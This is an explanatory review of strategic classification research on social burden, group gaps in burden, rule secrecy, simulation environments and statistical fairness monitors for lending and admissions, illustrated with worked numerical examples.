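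*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* further weakens the case for Nash equilibria by proving that no stable threshold exists if even a small random share of applicants never adapt. The bank can tell that applicants who don't adapt and have l between 0.5 and τ are worth accepting, so it has a reason to lower its threshold to 0.5. Once it does, weaker applicants adapt to get in, and the bank has to raise the threshold again. A bank that kept refitting its rule to the latest data would repeat this cycle. In the worked example, its threshold would move between 0.5 and some value below 0.625, so the social burden would stay below 0.326 but never settle.

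### Applicants who respond imperfectly

Good evidence suggests that many applicants do not respond optimally. If they did, their scores would bunch at the cutoff, with a gap just below it. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* points out that FICO scores from 2003 show no such pattern, although lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans. This evidence is not conclusive, because lenders may use different cutoffs and consider other information, which could hide bunching.

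A field experiment in Kenya gives more direct evidence. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that rewarded participants if it predicted they had high incomes. Participants who saw the app's formula tended to change their behavior in the direction it rewarded, though their responses varied widely. Those who did not see it often failed to move in that direction. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) reports a user study in which people misjudged how much each feature mattered, especially when a model had many features with unequal weights. It also shows theoretically that such mistakes can help or hurt the institution.

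*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* compares optimal responses with all other patterns of behavior that meet two conditions: nobody spends more than acceptance is worth, and anyone who gets in under one threshold would also get in under a lower one. Under mild further assumptions, optimal responses lead to the highest τ*, and therefore to the highest social burden. This is because no other behavior meeting these conditions gets more weak applicants over a given threshold, so the institution never needs a larger safety margin than it does under optimal responses.

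The paper's simulations of people with a noisy impression of the rule follow this pattern. Half of the 100,000 people were qualified, with features centered on 1, and half were unqualified, with features centered on 0. As their impressions got noisier, the most accurate threshold fell, and so did the social burden.

Social burden can fall even as the bank rejects more qualified applicants. Suppose that a random half of the applicants in the worked example never adapt. The most accurate threshold then falls from 0.75 to 0.625, and social burden falls from 0.5625 to 0.326. But the bank rejects 26.6 percent of qualified applicants, up from 25 percent, because those who do not adapt are accepted only if their l is already 0.625 or more. Social burden does not reflect this increase because its calculation leaves out whether applicants actually adapt.

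Qualified applicants fare even worse if the bank wrongly assumes that everyone adapts. It then keeps its threshold at 0.75 and rejects 40.6 percent of qualified applicants. Lowering the threshold to 0.625 would benefit them and raise the bank's accuracy from 0.719 to 0.734.

### Applicants who do not know the rule

Many lenders keep their formulas secret, so applicants have to guess the rule from other people's results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that designs its rule as if applicants knew it but does not publish it. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the lender's error rate when applicants have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it.

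If applicants slightly misjudge the threshold, many more can be wrongly rejected. Suppose the bank in the worked example uses a threshold of 0.75, but applicants believe it is 0.70. Those who adapt stop at 0.70, and those already between 0.70 and 0.75 do nothing because they think they are safe. The bank rejects both groups. Final wrongful rejections rise from 25 to 56.25 percent of qualified applicants, and accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.6875. If applicants instead believe the threshold is 0.80, some adapt more than they need to and others give up, but wrongful rejections rise only to 30.25 percent.

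Social burden is 0.5625 in all three cases because the bank uses the same rule in each. It therefore does not measure how much secrecy harms applicants who guess the rule wrong.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy changes outcomes only from acceptance to rejection. This can help the lender if most of the affected applicants are unqualified, so the price of opacity can be negative. But the number of unqualified applicants among them is at most the number of errors the lender would have made with a published rule. If secrecy affects more than twice as many applicants as that number of errors, most of them must be qualified, and the lender loses accuracy.

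One experiment tested the effect of keeping a lender's approval rule secret, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform, and simulated applicants who inferred the rule from other applicants' results. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few results, and by about 4 points even when each saw 4,096. When applicants saw few results, the lender denied roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have been approved had they known the rule. One applicant would have been approved without changing anything but, after seeing nearly all of their contacts denied, made changes that led to a denial. The experiment used Prosper's risk scores to decide who was qualified, so these figures do not show how many applicants who would have repaid were denied.

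Later work mostly supports the case against secrecy. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds that when applicants can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past rules, the institution can make more mistakes in the worst case. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) examines cases in which hiding a fixed rule helps the institution at first. In its experiment, this advantage disappeared once applicants had pooled 100 observations. Choosing at random among several rules remained more effective, because applicants could not work out which one they would face.

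### Where the trade-off weakens

An institution can also reveal part of its rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, the institution publishes several possible rules and commits to using one of them. Applicants are cautious and adapt only if they can satisfy every rule on the list. Social burden is then the average cost to qualified applicants of satisfying all the listed rules.

In an experiment with artificial data, the best single published rule was 88.4 percent accurate. All its errors were rejections of qualified applicants, and its burden was high. When the institution published three possible rules but used only a lenient one, accuracy rose to 99.2 percent and the burden was very low. The other two rules deterred unqualified applicants from adapting.

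This does not contradict the theorem of Milli and colleagues, because the experiment violates one of the theorem's assumptions. Applicants have two features, and the cost of a change depends on how far they move rather than on l alone. Rules therefore do not reduce to a single threshold, and the institution can raise the cost of adapting for unqualified applicants in particular. Being vague about a single threshold would not have the same effect. If the bank in the worked example announced only that its threshold was between 0.5 and 0.75, cautious applicants would aim for 0.75, and accuracy and burden would be the same as if it had published 0.75.

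*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* also reports tests on employment data from Alabama with simulated responses. Burden was highest among models of middling accuracy and lower among the most accurate ones, so greater accuracy did not always mean a higher burden. However, because the comparison covers many separately trained models, some of them poor, it does not show what happens when one institution tightens its rule.

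Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2026), in *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics*, find a similar trade-off when institutions and applicants keep adjusting to each other. In their model, institutions choose a medium or high threshold, qualified applicants choose whether to adapt, and unqualified applicants choose whether to fake their features or improve. Institutions and applicants tend to copy peers who are doing better. When half of the applicants are qualified and faking works against the medium threshold, institutions almost always end up using the high one. The institutions then make no errors, but every qualified applicant has to adapt.

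If institutions can detect faking at the medium threshold, they still make no errors, and qualified applicants get in without adapting. The trade-off in this model therefore arises because the medium threshold lets fakers through. But good detection does not always remove it. When Couto and colleagues reduced the number of institutions from 100 to 10, the high-burden outcome returned about 14 percent of the time, because chance can more easily push a small group toward the high threshold.

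## Unequal burdens between groups

Because social burden is an average over all qualified applicants, a moderate value can hide a group whose members face a much higher one. Milli and colleagues therefore also calculate it for each group separately and define the social gap as the difference:

G = B₂ − B₁

Here B₂ is the social burden of the disadvantaged group (group 2) and B₁ that of the better-off group (group 1). A positive gap means that qualified members of group 2 would face a higher average cost to be accepted. Milli and colleagues worry that this cost may keep some qualified people from applying, and that those who get in may still be paying it off afterward, for instance through student loans.

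The gap can arise because qualified members of group 2 have lower scores, or because the same change is harder for them to make. Milli and colleagues prove a theorem about each case.

### Lower scores among the qualified

As before, l is the chance of success given an applicant's features before anyone adapts. F₁(l) and F₂(l) are the shares of qualified applicants in groups 1 and 2 whose chance is l or lower. Group 2 is "disadvantaged in features" if F₂(l) is greater than F₁(l) for every l between 0 and 1. The institution then wrongly rejects a larger share of qualified applicants in group 2 than in group 1 before anyone adapts, whatever single threshold it sets.

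Burdens can be unequal even if the groups are equally qualified. Suppose an employer counts grammatical errors in job applications because careless people make more of them. Non-native speakers of English also make errors for reasons other than carelessness, so the careful ones get a lower estimated chance of success than equally careful native speakers. Burdens can also be unequal if one group has a lower overall rate of success and a model can predict who belongs to it from names or zip codes. The model will then give lower estimates to everyone in the group, including the qualified.

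By the theorem, if group 2 is disadvantaged in features and both groups face the same costs, the gap is positive at every threshold above zero and grows as the threshold rises. Besides the earlier assumptions about costs, this result requires a "likelihood condition", under which the derivative of the cost c(l, τ) with respect to l does not increase as τ rises. This means that starting slightly further behind adds at least as much to the cost at a high threshold as at a low one. Linear costs meet this condition, as do costs that rise more and more steeply with the distance to the threshold.

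With linear costs, the proof is short. Suppose each unit of l costs α. Raising the threshold slightly adds the same amount to the burden of every qualified applicant below it and nothing to anyone else's. More of group 2 is below it, so group 2's average rises faster. Adding up these increases gives

G(τ) = α ∫ [F₂(l) − F₁(l)] dl, from l = 0 to τ

The expression in brackets is always positive, so the gap is positive and keeps growing. For other costs, a weight that depends on l and τ replaces α, and the likelihood condition ensures that this weight never decreases as τ rises.

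The gap can shrink if the condition fails. Suppose a preparation course costs 0.4 to join plus 0.01 for each point gained, and that qualified applicants all score 65 in group 1 and 55 in group 2. At a threshold of 60, only group 2 needs the course, and the gap is 0.45. Raising the threshold to 70 gives group 1 a burden of 0.45 and group 2 a burden of 0.55, so the gap falls to 0.10 even though both groups are worse off.

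Milli and colleagues add a corollary about accuracy. An institution can be more accurate than it would be at τ₀ only by raising its threshold, so under the theorem's conditions any such gain also widens the gap. (The corollary as printed has "non-decreasing" where the theorem has "non-increasing", which appears to be a slip.)

### Higher costs for the same change

Group 2 is "disadvantaged in cost" if every change costs its members κ times as much as it costs members of group 1, with κ greater than 1. If the qualified members of both groups have the same features, each one in group 2 has κ times the burden of a counterpart in group 1. So B₂ = κB₁, and

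G = (κ − 1)B₁

B₁ never falls as the threshold rises, so the gap never falls either. This theorem doesn't need the likelihood condition.

Milli and colleagues give the example of a policy that lets professors of either sex stop the tenure clock for a year after the birth of a child. The gap between men's and women's tenure rates grew after universities adopted it, possibly because men did more research during the year. They also note that many high-achieving students from low-income families don't apply to selective colleges, even though financial aid would often make these colleges cheaper for them. They attribute this to a lack of information, which they treat as a higher cost of adapting. Real differences like these are unlikely to multiply every cost by the same κ, but the formula shows how a difference in costs affects the gap in burden between groups.

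Suppose the ten qualified applicants from the earlier college example are in group 1 and have a burden of 0.05 per point. Ten others with the same scores are in group 2 and have a burden of 0.10 per point, so κ is 2.

| | Threshold 60 | Threshold 70 | Threshold 80 | Threshold 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social burden, group 1 | 0.39 | 0.755 | 1.23 | 2.23 |
| Social burden, group 2 | 0.78 | 1.51 | 2.46 | 4.46 |
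| Social gap | 0.39 | 0.755 | 1.23 | 2.23 |
| Capped loss, group 1 | 0.32 | 0.575 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Capped loss, group 2 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Difference in capped loss | 0.10 | 0.155 | 0.11 | 0 |

### Why the gap in social utility can shrink

Milli and colleagues concede that their result is weaker for social utility. Group 2 still never does better than group 1, but the difference between them doesn't necessarily grow with the threshold.

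The last three rows of the table show why. Social utility is 1 minus the capped loss, and no applicant's capped loss can exceed 1, the value of a place. Members of group 2 reach that limit when they are 10 points short, and members of group 1 when they are 20 points short. When the threshold rises from 70 to 80, most of group 2 has already reached the limit, so its average loss rises by 0.22, compared with 0.265 for group 1. At 100, getting in would cost every qualified applicant in both groups more than a place is worth, so they all lose 1 and the difference between the groups is zero.

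The social gap is largest at that same threshold because, like social burden, it still includes costs that nobody will incur. The claim that stricter rules always widen inequality between groups therefore depends partly on including those costs.

### The credit-score study

Milli and colleagues illustrated both theorems with the earlier sample of 301,536 FICO scores, comparing Black and white borrowers who had repaid. For every score, the share of Black repayers who scored at or below it was at least as large as the share of white repayers who did. Creditworthy Black borrowers were therefore disadvantaged in features.

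Milli and colleagues then calculated the gap at thresholds from 0 to 100, using their linear cost of α per point. The gap rose with the threshold, and it rose faster for larger α. The effect of α follows from the linear cost, which makes the gap α times the difference between the groups' average shortfalls, so only the difference in scores comes from the data.

A second calculation also assumed that Black borrowers face a higher cost for each point they add to their credit score. Milli and colleagues find this plausible because reducing debt can raise a score, and a persistent wage gap makes it harder for Black borrowers to reduce debt. The gap in social burden between groups again rose with the threshold, and the rise was steep even for moderate values of κ.

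Neither theorem strictly covers a group with both disadvantages, but an example shows how they compound. Suppose qualified applicants are on average 5 points short in group 1 and 10 points short in group 2, counting those above the threshold as zero. If the burden is 0.05 per point for everyone, the gap in average burden is 0.25. If both groups were 5 points short but group 2's burden per point were double, the gap would also be 0.25. With both disadvantages, group 2's average burden is 1 and the gap is 0.75, more than the two separate gaps combined.

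This study applies a range of thresholds to fixed data rather than simulating repeated lending, so nobody in it takes out a loan or improves a score, and the makeup of the groups doesn't change in response to earlier decisions. Milli and colleagues also chose the values of α and κ rather than estimating them from what borrowers spend. The study is therefore good evidence that a single, stricter threshold would widen the gap if costs were roughly linear, but it can't show how large the gap is.

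### Equal true positive rates with unequal burdens

Both theorems assume that everyone faces the same threshold. A bank could instead set a separate threshold for each group so that the groups' true positive rates match. Barrainkua and colleagues explain that this removes only one source of unequal burden, because groups can also differ in their costs and in how far their wrongly rejected members are from acceptance.

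Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, derive what remains. If a rule rejects the same share P of each group and each point costs 1, the gap is

G = P × (d₂ − d₁)

where d₁ and d₂ are the average distances between each group's rejected members and that group's threshold. The formula works for qualified applicants or for all applicants, as long as P and the distances refer to the same people. Take the earlier bank that wrongly rejects 20 percent of the qualified applicants in each group, who are 2 points short in one and 30 in the other. The gap is 0.2 × 28 = 5.6 points, or 0.28 if a point costs 0.05. For costs that aren't linear, Keswani and Celis give an upper and a lower limit on the gap, based on how quickly costs change with an applicant's starting score.

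They also tried all 10,000 pairs of whole-number thresholds from 1 to 100 on the credit scores of Black and white borrowers. Among pairs that accepted nearly equal shares of both groups, the gap ranged from −12 to 30 points, where a negative gap means a higher burden for white borrowers. This range covers all applicants, qualified or not, and includes thresholds that no bank would use. With both thresholds at 100, for example, the bank would accept almost nobody from either group, so the acceptance rates would match and the gap would be close to the difference between the groups' average scores.

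Keswani and Celis describe burden as the cost that applicants incur when they respond optimally, and attribute this definition to Milli and colleagues. Under that definition, applicants who give up would have no burden. But their formulas include the full cost of reaching the threshold for every rejected applicant, which is how Milli and colleagues calculate burden.

### Limiting the gap directly

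Keswani and Celis propose adding a limit on the gap when training a model. On the credit scores, their most accurate pair of thresholds under such a limit had an accuracy of 0.86 and a gap of −0.03 points among qualified applicants. The most accurate pair without a limit had an accuracy of 0.88.

Their second experiment used census data on about 251,000 Californians, with a model that predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They assumed that any change in occupation, type of employer or working hours is twice as hard for Black people as for white people.

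| Model | Accuracy | Black acceptance rate minus white rate | Burden gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.84 | −0.11 | 2.23 |
| Roughly equal acceptance rates | 0.83 | 0.01 | 1.12 |
| Limited burden gap | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Equalizing acceptance rates removed only half of the gap in burden. Removing nearly all of it required accepting Black people at a rate 24 percentage points higher than white people. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that Black people's costs are double those of white people. If the true difference were smaller, the same model would impose a higher burden on white people. Keswani and Celis acknowledge that the method may not work well if the institution has wrong information about costs.

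An institution could also subsidize the disadvantaged group's costs, but Hu and colleagues found that this can leave everyone worse off.

### How a small gap can hide high burdens

Barrainkua and colleagues argue that the gap in social burden between groups is a poor target on its own, because an institution can close it by making acceptance harder for the better-off group, without helping anyone. They recommend also reporting the worst-group burden, the highest social burden of any group. For example, the gap is 0.3 when two groups have burdens of 0.1 and 0.4, and zero when both have a burden of 1, but both groups are better off in the first case.

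In one extreme example, they took a neural network trained on the Adult census data and adjusted it with a method from Hardt, Price and Srebro, which changes some decisions at random to equalize true positive rates. The rates for men and women both became zero, so the adjusted model accepted no qualified person of either sex. Accuracy fell only from 0.81 to 0.80, because about four fifths of the people in the data were unqualified.

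Burdens were calculated with Growing Spheres, a recourse algorithm that searches at random in an expanding region around a person's features until it finds a point the model accepts. The worst-group burden rose from 4.73 to 24.46, and the gap between groups rose from 0.54 to 13.98. These figures are imprecise, since the standard deviation of the worst-group burden across ten runs was about 25. Still, equal true positive rates did not protect either group here. On two credit datasets, the same method for equalizing true positive rates narrowed the difference by lowering the better-off group's rate rather than raising the other's.

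### Training a model to reduce burdens

Barrainkua and colleagues' own method, MISOB (short for "minimax social burden"), changes how much each person counts in training. It works as follows:

1. Train a model in the usual way until it is reasonably accurate.
2. Use a recourse algorithm to calculate the burden of each qualified person in the training data. Everyone else gets a burden of zero.
3. Give each person a weight of 1 + αN × (own burden ÷ total burden), where N is the number of people and α, which is not the cost per point here, sets the strength of the adjustment.
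4. Retrain the model with these weights, so that errors on people with high burdens count for more, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the training data consist of the ten qualified college applicants from group 1, and the current model has a threshold of 60. The applicants' burdens add up to 3.9. With α at 0.3, the value used in the main experiments, the applicant who scores 30 has a burden of 1.5 and gets a weight of 1 + 3 × 1.5/3.9, or about 2.15. The applicant who scores 56 gets about 1.15, and those already accepted get 1. Retraining therefore puts the most weight on accepting the qualified people who are furthest from acceptance.

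MISOB doesn't use race or gender in training, so an institution can apply it without collecting that data. The institution needs the data only to check the results for each group.

On the Adult data, with groups defined by race and recourse from Growing Spheres, the results were:

| | Before MISOB | After MISOB |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group burden | 4.56 | 3.01 |
| Gap between groups | 0.03 | 0.85 |
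| Lowest true positive rate | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.82 |

MISOB lowered the average burden for every racial group, from between 4.53 and 4.56 to between 2.16 and 3.01. The gap between groups widened, however, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would conclude that the model had become much less fair. The worst-group burden also fell by more than a third with each of the other two recourse algorithms. The change in accuracy is within the variation between runs.

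Most of the improvement probably came from fewer wrongful rejections rather than easier recourse. If the group with the lowest true positive rate also had the highest burden, the share of its qualified members the model rejected fell from 73 to 48 percent. Dividing the burden by this share gives an average distance of about 6.2 before and 6.3 after, so those still rejected were no closer to acceptance.

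The paper's text defines the worst group's burden as the maximum across groups, but equation 7, which lists the measures used in the experiments, prints "min". This is probably a typo, and it doesn't change the conclusion. If 4.56 and 3.01 were the lowest group burdens, adding the gaps would put the highest at 4.59 before and 3.86 after, so every group's burden would still fall.

A more important limitation is that cost is again a geometric distance between two sets of features, so a fall from 4.56 to 3.01 doesn't show how much effort anyone would save. The people in the Adult data, which come from the 1994 census, also weren't applying for anything.

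The tests on credit data are closer to lending but less conclusive. In a sample of 1,000 people from a German bank, with age groups instead of racial ones, MISOB cut the neural network's worst-group burden from 30.92 to 13.78, but the standard deviations were larger than the averages. In a larger dataset called Give Me Some Credit, it cut that burden from 3.27 to 1.65, but the model was only 56 percent accurate on data split evenly between qualified and unqualified people, barely better than guessing.

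Barrainkua and colleagues also found that values of α above 0.5 can reduce accuracy. They haven't proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model.

### Similar applicants who pay different amounts

Comparing group averages can also miss unequal treatment of similar individuals. In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, Zuo and Khalili (2026) require that a small difference in features lead to only a small difference in an applicant's cost. They prove that, under certain conditions, no fixed threshold can meet this requirement. At the college with a threshold of 60, an applicant in group 1 who scores 40 gets in at a cost of 1, while one who scores 39 gives up and incurs no cost.

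This jump is in spending. Individual burden differs only slightly, at 1 for the first applicant and 1.05 for the second. Outcomes also jump, because only one of them is admitted.

Zuo and Khalili's solution is to draw the threshold at random from a range. If the college drew it uniformly between 50 and 70 and applicants responded to the threshold drawn, the first applicant would get in 50 percent of the time and incur an average cost of 0.375. The second would get in 45 percent of the time and incur an average cost of about 0.35. They show how to find the most accurate distribution of thresholds that is smooth enough to meet their requirement, and extend the method to equalize acceptance rates between groups with different costs.

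### How transparency affects the groups

Keeping a fixed rule secret changes neither social burden nor the social gap, but it can still affect one group more than another. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025) study this in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, using a model where applicants try to get the highest score they can rather than pass a threshold. Applicants see a noisy version of the weights in the scoring formula, and one group has lower costs of changing its features.

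Avasarala and colleagues compare how much each group's score improves and how much it gains after subtracting costs. They don't calculate social burden. (They do use "burden" as a label for cases in which the lower-cost group gains less than the other.)

The first case is naive applicants, who take the noisy information at face value. As noise increases, the difference in average score gains between the groups stays the same, but the lower-cost group's advantage after costs shrinks and eventually reverses. That group makes larger changes, so it wastes more effort when it works on the wrong features.

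For example, suppose there is one feature, and each unit of it adds 1 to the score. A change of size d costs d²/2 in group 1 and d² in group 2. With full information, group 1 gains 0.5 after costs and group 2 gains 0.25. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the groups are equal, but only because neither gains anything on average from adapting. If it is 2, group 1 loses 1.5 and group 2 loses 0.75. Avasarala and colleagues likewise note that moderate noise can equalize the groups, but that both do best with full information.

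If applicants are Bayesian, they combine the noisy information with their prior beliefs and trust it less when it is noisier. This prevents extreme overspending, so the difference between the groups stays bounded. The difference is often smallest when the institution reveals part of the rule, but the best amount to reveal depends on how accurate and confident applicants' prior beliefs were.

The groups may also start with different knowledge of the rule. Revealing more about it can narrow the difference in score gains if the higher-cost group knew less at the start, but can widen it if the lower-cost group knew less, because that group can act on the new information more easily.

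## Measuring burden over repeated admissions and lending decisions

A college that admits a new class every year has different applicants each time and may change its threshold in between. Social burden then has a separate value for each year, and anyone reporting it must decide whom to count each year and how to combine the values. Some researchers study repeated decisions in simulations, where every applicant's original score is known. Others have built monitors that estimate burden from the decisions of a system already in use.

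### Google's ML-fairness-gym

Srinivasan and colleagues at Google released ML-fairness-gym in 2020, along with a paper that used it to simulate bank loans, college admissions and the allocation of limited attention across many sites. The gym divides a simulation into three parts. An environment holds the applicants and determines what happens to them after each decision. An agent, such as a bank, receives information about each applicant and accepts or rejects them. Metrics evaluate the outcome using the environment's history.

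According to *Environments*, the gym's guide to its simulated settings, the settings do not assess fairness. The user has to choose the metrics, and the same run can look fair by one metric and unfair by another. The guide also describes the settings as stylized toy examples and warns that good performance in one is not enough to certify a system for real use.

In the admissions setting of Srinivasan's gym, applicants can change their scores at a cost to get a better decision, and social burden is calculated from such costs. *Policy Fairness in Sequential Allocations under Bias Dynamics*, a later paper on college admissions, notes that the Google researchers used a different measure of social welfare for each application. Results for admissions therefore can't be compared directly with results for lending. Srinivasan's post presents results only for lending.

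### A college that learns its threshold

In the simulated college described earlier, applicants prepare for an announced threshold, and the college uses its graduation records to set the next one. The simulation determines at random whether each student graduates, based on that student's chance of success before adapting. The simulation can calculate social burden once the college announces the threshold, before any applicant adapts.

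Suppose a college's applicants are like the bank's in the earlier example. Their chances of success, l, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and reaching the threshold τ costs 4(τ − l), so they will make up a shortfall of at most 0.25. The college starts with a threshold of 0.5, which would be best if nobody adapted. Each year it checks the students it admitted exactly at the threshold, and if fewer than half of them graduated, it raises the threshold by 0.05. Every year's new applicants have the same spread of chances.

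In the first year, everyone between 0.25 and 0.5 adapts to reach exactly 0.5. These students have an average chance of only 37.5 percent, so the college raises its threshold, then raises it twice more before stopping.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Graduation rate at the threshold | 37.5% | 42.5% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Accuracy after adaptation | 0.688 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 0.740 |
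| Social burden | 0.167 | 0.222 | 0.288 | 0.366 |
| Mean spending by qualified applicants | 0.083 | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.121 |
| Wrongful rejections after adaptation | 6.25% | 9% | 12.25% | 16% |

Social burden more than doubles from year 1 to year 4, although the applicants stay the same and the college only reacts to its own graduation records. A study of the first year alone would therefore report less than half of the burden in year 4. Spending rises by only 45 percent, because applicants who are priced out and spend nothing bear a growing share of the burden, from half in year 1 to two thirds in year 4.

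The result also depends on how the college learns. If it raised its threshold in steps of 0.1, it would go from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.7 and stop, because students at the threshold would then have an average chance of graduating of 57.5 percent. Social burden would settle at 0.457, a quarter higher than with the smaller steps. The college wouldn't know it had raised the threshold more than necessary, because it never sees whether the applicants it rejected would have graduated. Researchers who report a final burden from a simulation should therefore also report the learning rule, and ideally try several.

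### What the lending simulation measures

In the gym's lending simulation, scores change after the bank's decision rather than before it. Srinivasan divides the applicants into two groups that start with different distributions of credit scores. The simulation compares a bank that maximizes profit with one that does so while keeping the two groups' true positive rates equal at every step. Srinivasan reports each group's number of loans, average credit and true positive rate, along with the bank's cash. The results do not include social burden, and the description of the simulation gives no cost of raising a score from which to calculate it.

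The bank that equalized true positive rates sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than the profit-maximizing bank did. As a result, the group's credit scores fell more, and the credit gap between the groups grew wider, than under the profit-maximizing bank. But the group also received significantly more loans. Srinivasan concludes that either bank could be called better for the group, depending on whether its welfare is measured by credit scores or loans.

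Social burden would be a third measure, and it may not agree with the other two. Suppose a typical qualified member of the disadvantaged group scores 54. This applicant is 6 points short of the profit-maximizing bank's threshold of 60 and 2 points short of the other bank's threshold of 56. If lending at the lower threshold eventually reduces the group's scores by 3 points, the applicant is 5 points short and better off than at the first bank. If it reduces them by 5 points, the applicant is 7 points short and worse off. The lower threshold increases the burden only if the group's scores fall by more than the 4-point difference between the thresholds, which can't be determined from the number of loans or the average score alone.

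Another problem with adding a burden calculation to this simulation is that a borrower who defaults would count for less in an average over qualified applicants. The chance of repaying depends on the score, so the program treats every drop in a borrower's score as a real drop in the chance of repaying.

For example, suppose a borrower with a score of 60 and an 80 percent chance of repaying gets a loan at a threshold of 60 and then defaults. Each point below the threshold adds 0.05 to the borrower's burden, which is then multiplied by the chance of repaying. If the default lowers the score to 52, where the program assigns a 50 percent chance, the borrower adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the total burden. If it lowers the score to 42, where the program assigns a 10 percent chance, the borrower adds only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, despite being much further from a loan. If the default was bad luck and the true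 chance is still 80 percent, the borrower at 42 should add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, eight times as much.

### Monitoring burden from a stream of admissions

Simulations show what would happen if people behaved as assumed, while a monitor estimates a measure from a real system's decisions as it runs. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes monitors that give an updated estimate with a margin of error after every event. One of its examples is social burden in college admissions.

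They model admissions as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each round begins with a random candidate and reveals whether the candidate is qualified, a state they call g. If so, the next state is the amount of money the candidate invested to get in, from 0 to N units. The monitor does not know the probabilities and has to estimate them. Henzinger and colleagues specify social burden as

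1 · v_g1 + 2 · v_g2 + … + N · v_gN

where v_gj is the probability that a qualified candidate invests j units. The expression is therefore the average investment of qualified candidates.

One unit is a tenth of the value of a place. With the ten qualified applicants from earlier and a threshold of 60, three invest 2, 4 and 6 units, and the other seven invest nothing. The expression equals 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.2 units, or 0.12 of the value of a place. This is the mean spending from the earlier table, whereas the social burden is 0.39.

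*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) extends the method and repeats the admissions example, again with states that represent money invested by a truly eligible candidate. In both papers, the monitor followed a simulated Markov chain rather than a real college. The burden expression had 19 arithmetic operators, which corresponds to N = 10. On a 2017 laptop, the monitor took 53.8 microseconds per step and used 46 registers, the variables that hold its counts. Its 95 percent intervals, averaged over ten runs, were centered on the true value.

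The 2023 paper also tests a Bayesian monitor, which starts from a prior belief about the probabilities and revises it after each event. It took 184.6 microseconds and used 102 registers. Its estimates varied drastically with the prior, so two auditors with different priors could disagree about the same college, at least until they had seen many applicants.

Both versions require data on which candidates are qualified. Nobody observes whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid, so in the lending example Henzinger and colleagues multiply a group's approval rate by the repayment rate among its approved members, then divide by the group's overall repayment rate, which they assume is known. For the bank that accepted 700 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 640 repaid, this gives 0.64 ÷ 0.8, the correct true positive rate of 80 percent. In the admissions example, the chain instead includes whether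 each candidate is qualified, which a real college learns only years later and only about the students it admits.

### A reading of zero when every qualified applicant is priced out

The monitors record the money applicants invest, so they miss the burden on those who give up. At a threshold of 100, all ten qualified applicants would have to pay more than a place is worth, so none of them invests and the college admits none of them. The monitor records zero, although the social burden is 2.23.

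Henzinger and colleagues write that the value should be close to 0 for the college to count as fair to society. By that standard, a college that rejects every qualified applicant is perfectly fair. More data would make the mistake worse, because the margin of error around zero would shrink.

Their definition agrees with Milli and colleagues' when every qualified applicant who needs to adapt does so at the lowest possible cost. Henzinger and colleagues have a similar situation in mind, in which the cutoff is too hard for unqualified students to reach but easy for qualified ones. But a monitor is meant to check whether this situation holds, so it shouldn't assume that it does.

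The simplest correction is to keep the expression and change what the states record. If each state recorded the cost an applicant would need to incur, five of the ten applicants at a threshold of 60 would have costs of 2, 4, 6, 12 and 15 units, and the expression would give the correct value of 3.9 units, or 0.39. This requires N to be at least 15 and the monitor to know applicants' original scores and costs, which the college may never see.

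Another correction needs only information that the college has about each qualified applicant. The monitor could add a state for rejection and give it a weight of 10 units, the full value of a place. At a threshold of 60, two of the ten applicants stay rejected, so the expression becomes 1.2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.2 units. This is the capped loss of 0.32 from earlier. At a threshold of 100 the reading would be 1, which correctly shows that each qualified applicant has lost a place. (An applicant who prepares and still fails would need a higher weight, since that applicant loses both the place and the money.)

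### How many applicants a monitor needs

The monitor's margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from the true mean. If the observations lie in a range of width R and the monitor has seen n qualified applicants, the margin is

ε = R × √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance of error. For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the margin is about 1.36 × R/√n.

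The choice of R strongly affects the margin. Henzinger and colleagues calculate R by letting every probability in the expression vary freely between 0 and 1. With N = 10, this gives a range from 0 to 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units. But an applicant invests only one amount, so the probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and the average can't exceed 10 units. Using 10 instead of 55 would make the margin 5.5 times smaller without making it less reliable.

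The 2025 paper adds a distinction between pointwise and uniformly sound monitors. A pointwise sound monitor has at least a 95 percent chance of being right at any given moment, while a uniformly sound one has at least a 95 percent chance of never being wrong. An auditor who checks the reading every day and acts the first time it crosses a limit needs the uniform guarantee. Henzinger and colleagues use the example of a fair coin to prove that a pointwise monitor left running forever is certain to be wrong at some point.

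Their formulas give these margins after 1,000 qualified applicants, in units of the value of a place:

| Range assumed | Pointwise margin | Uniform margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (amounts are exclusive) | ±0.04 | ±0.10 |
| 0 to 5.5 (probabilities vary freely) | ±0.24 | ±0.56 |

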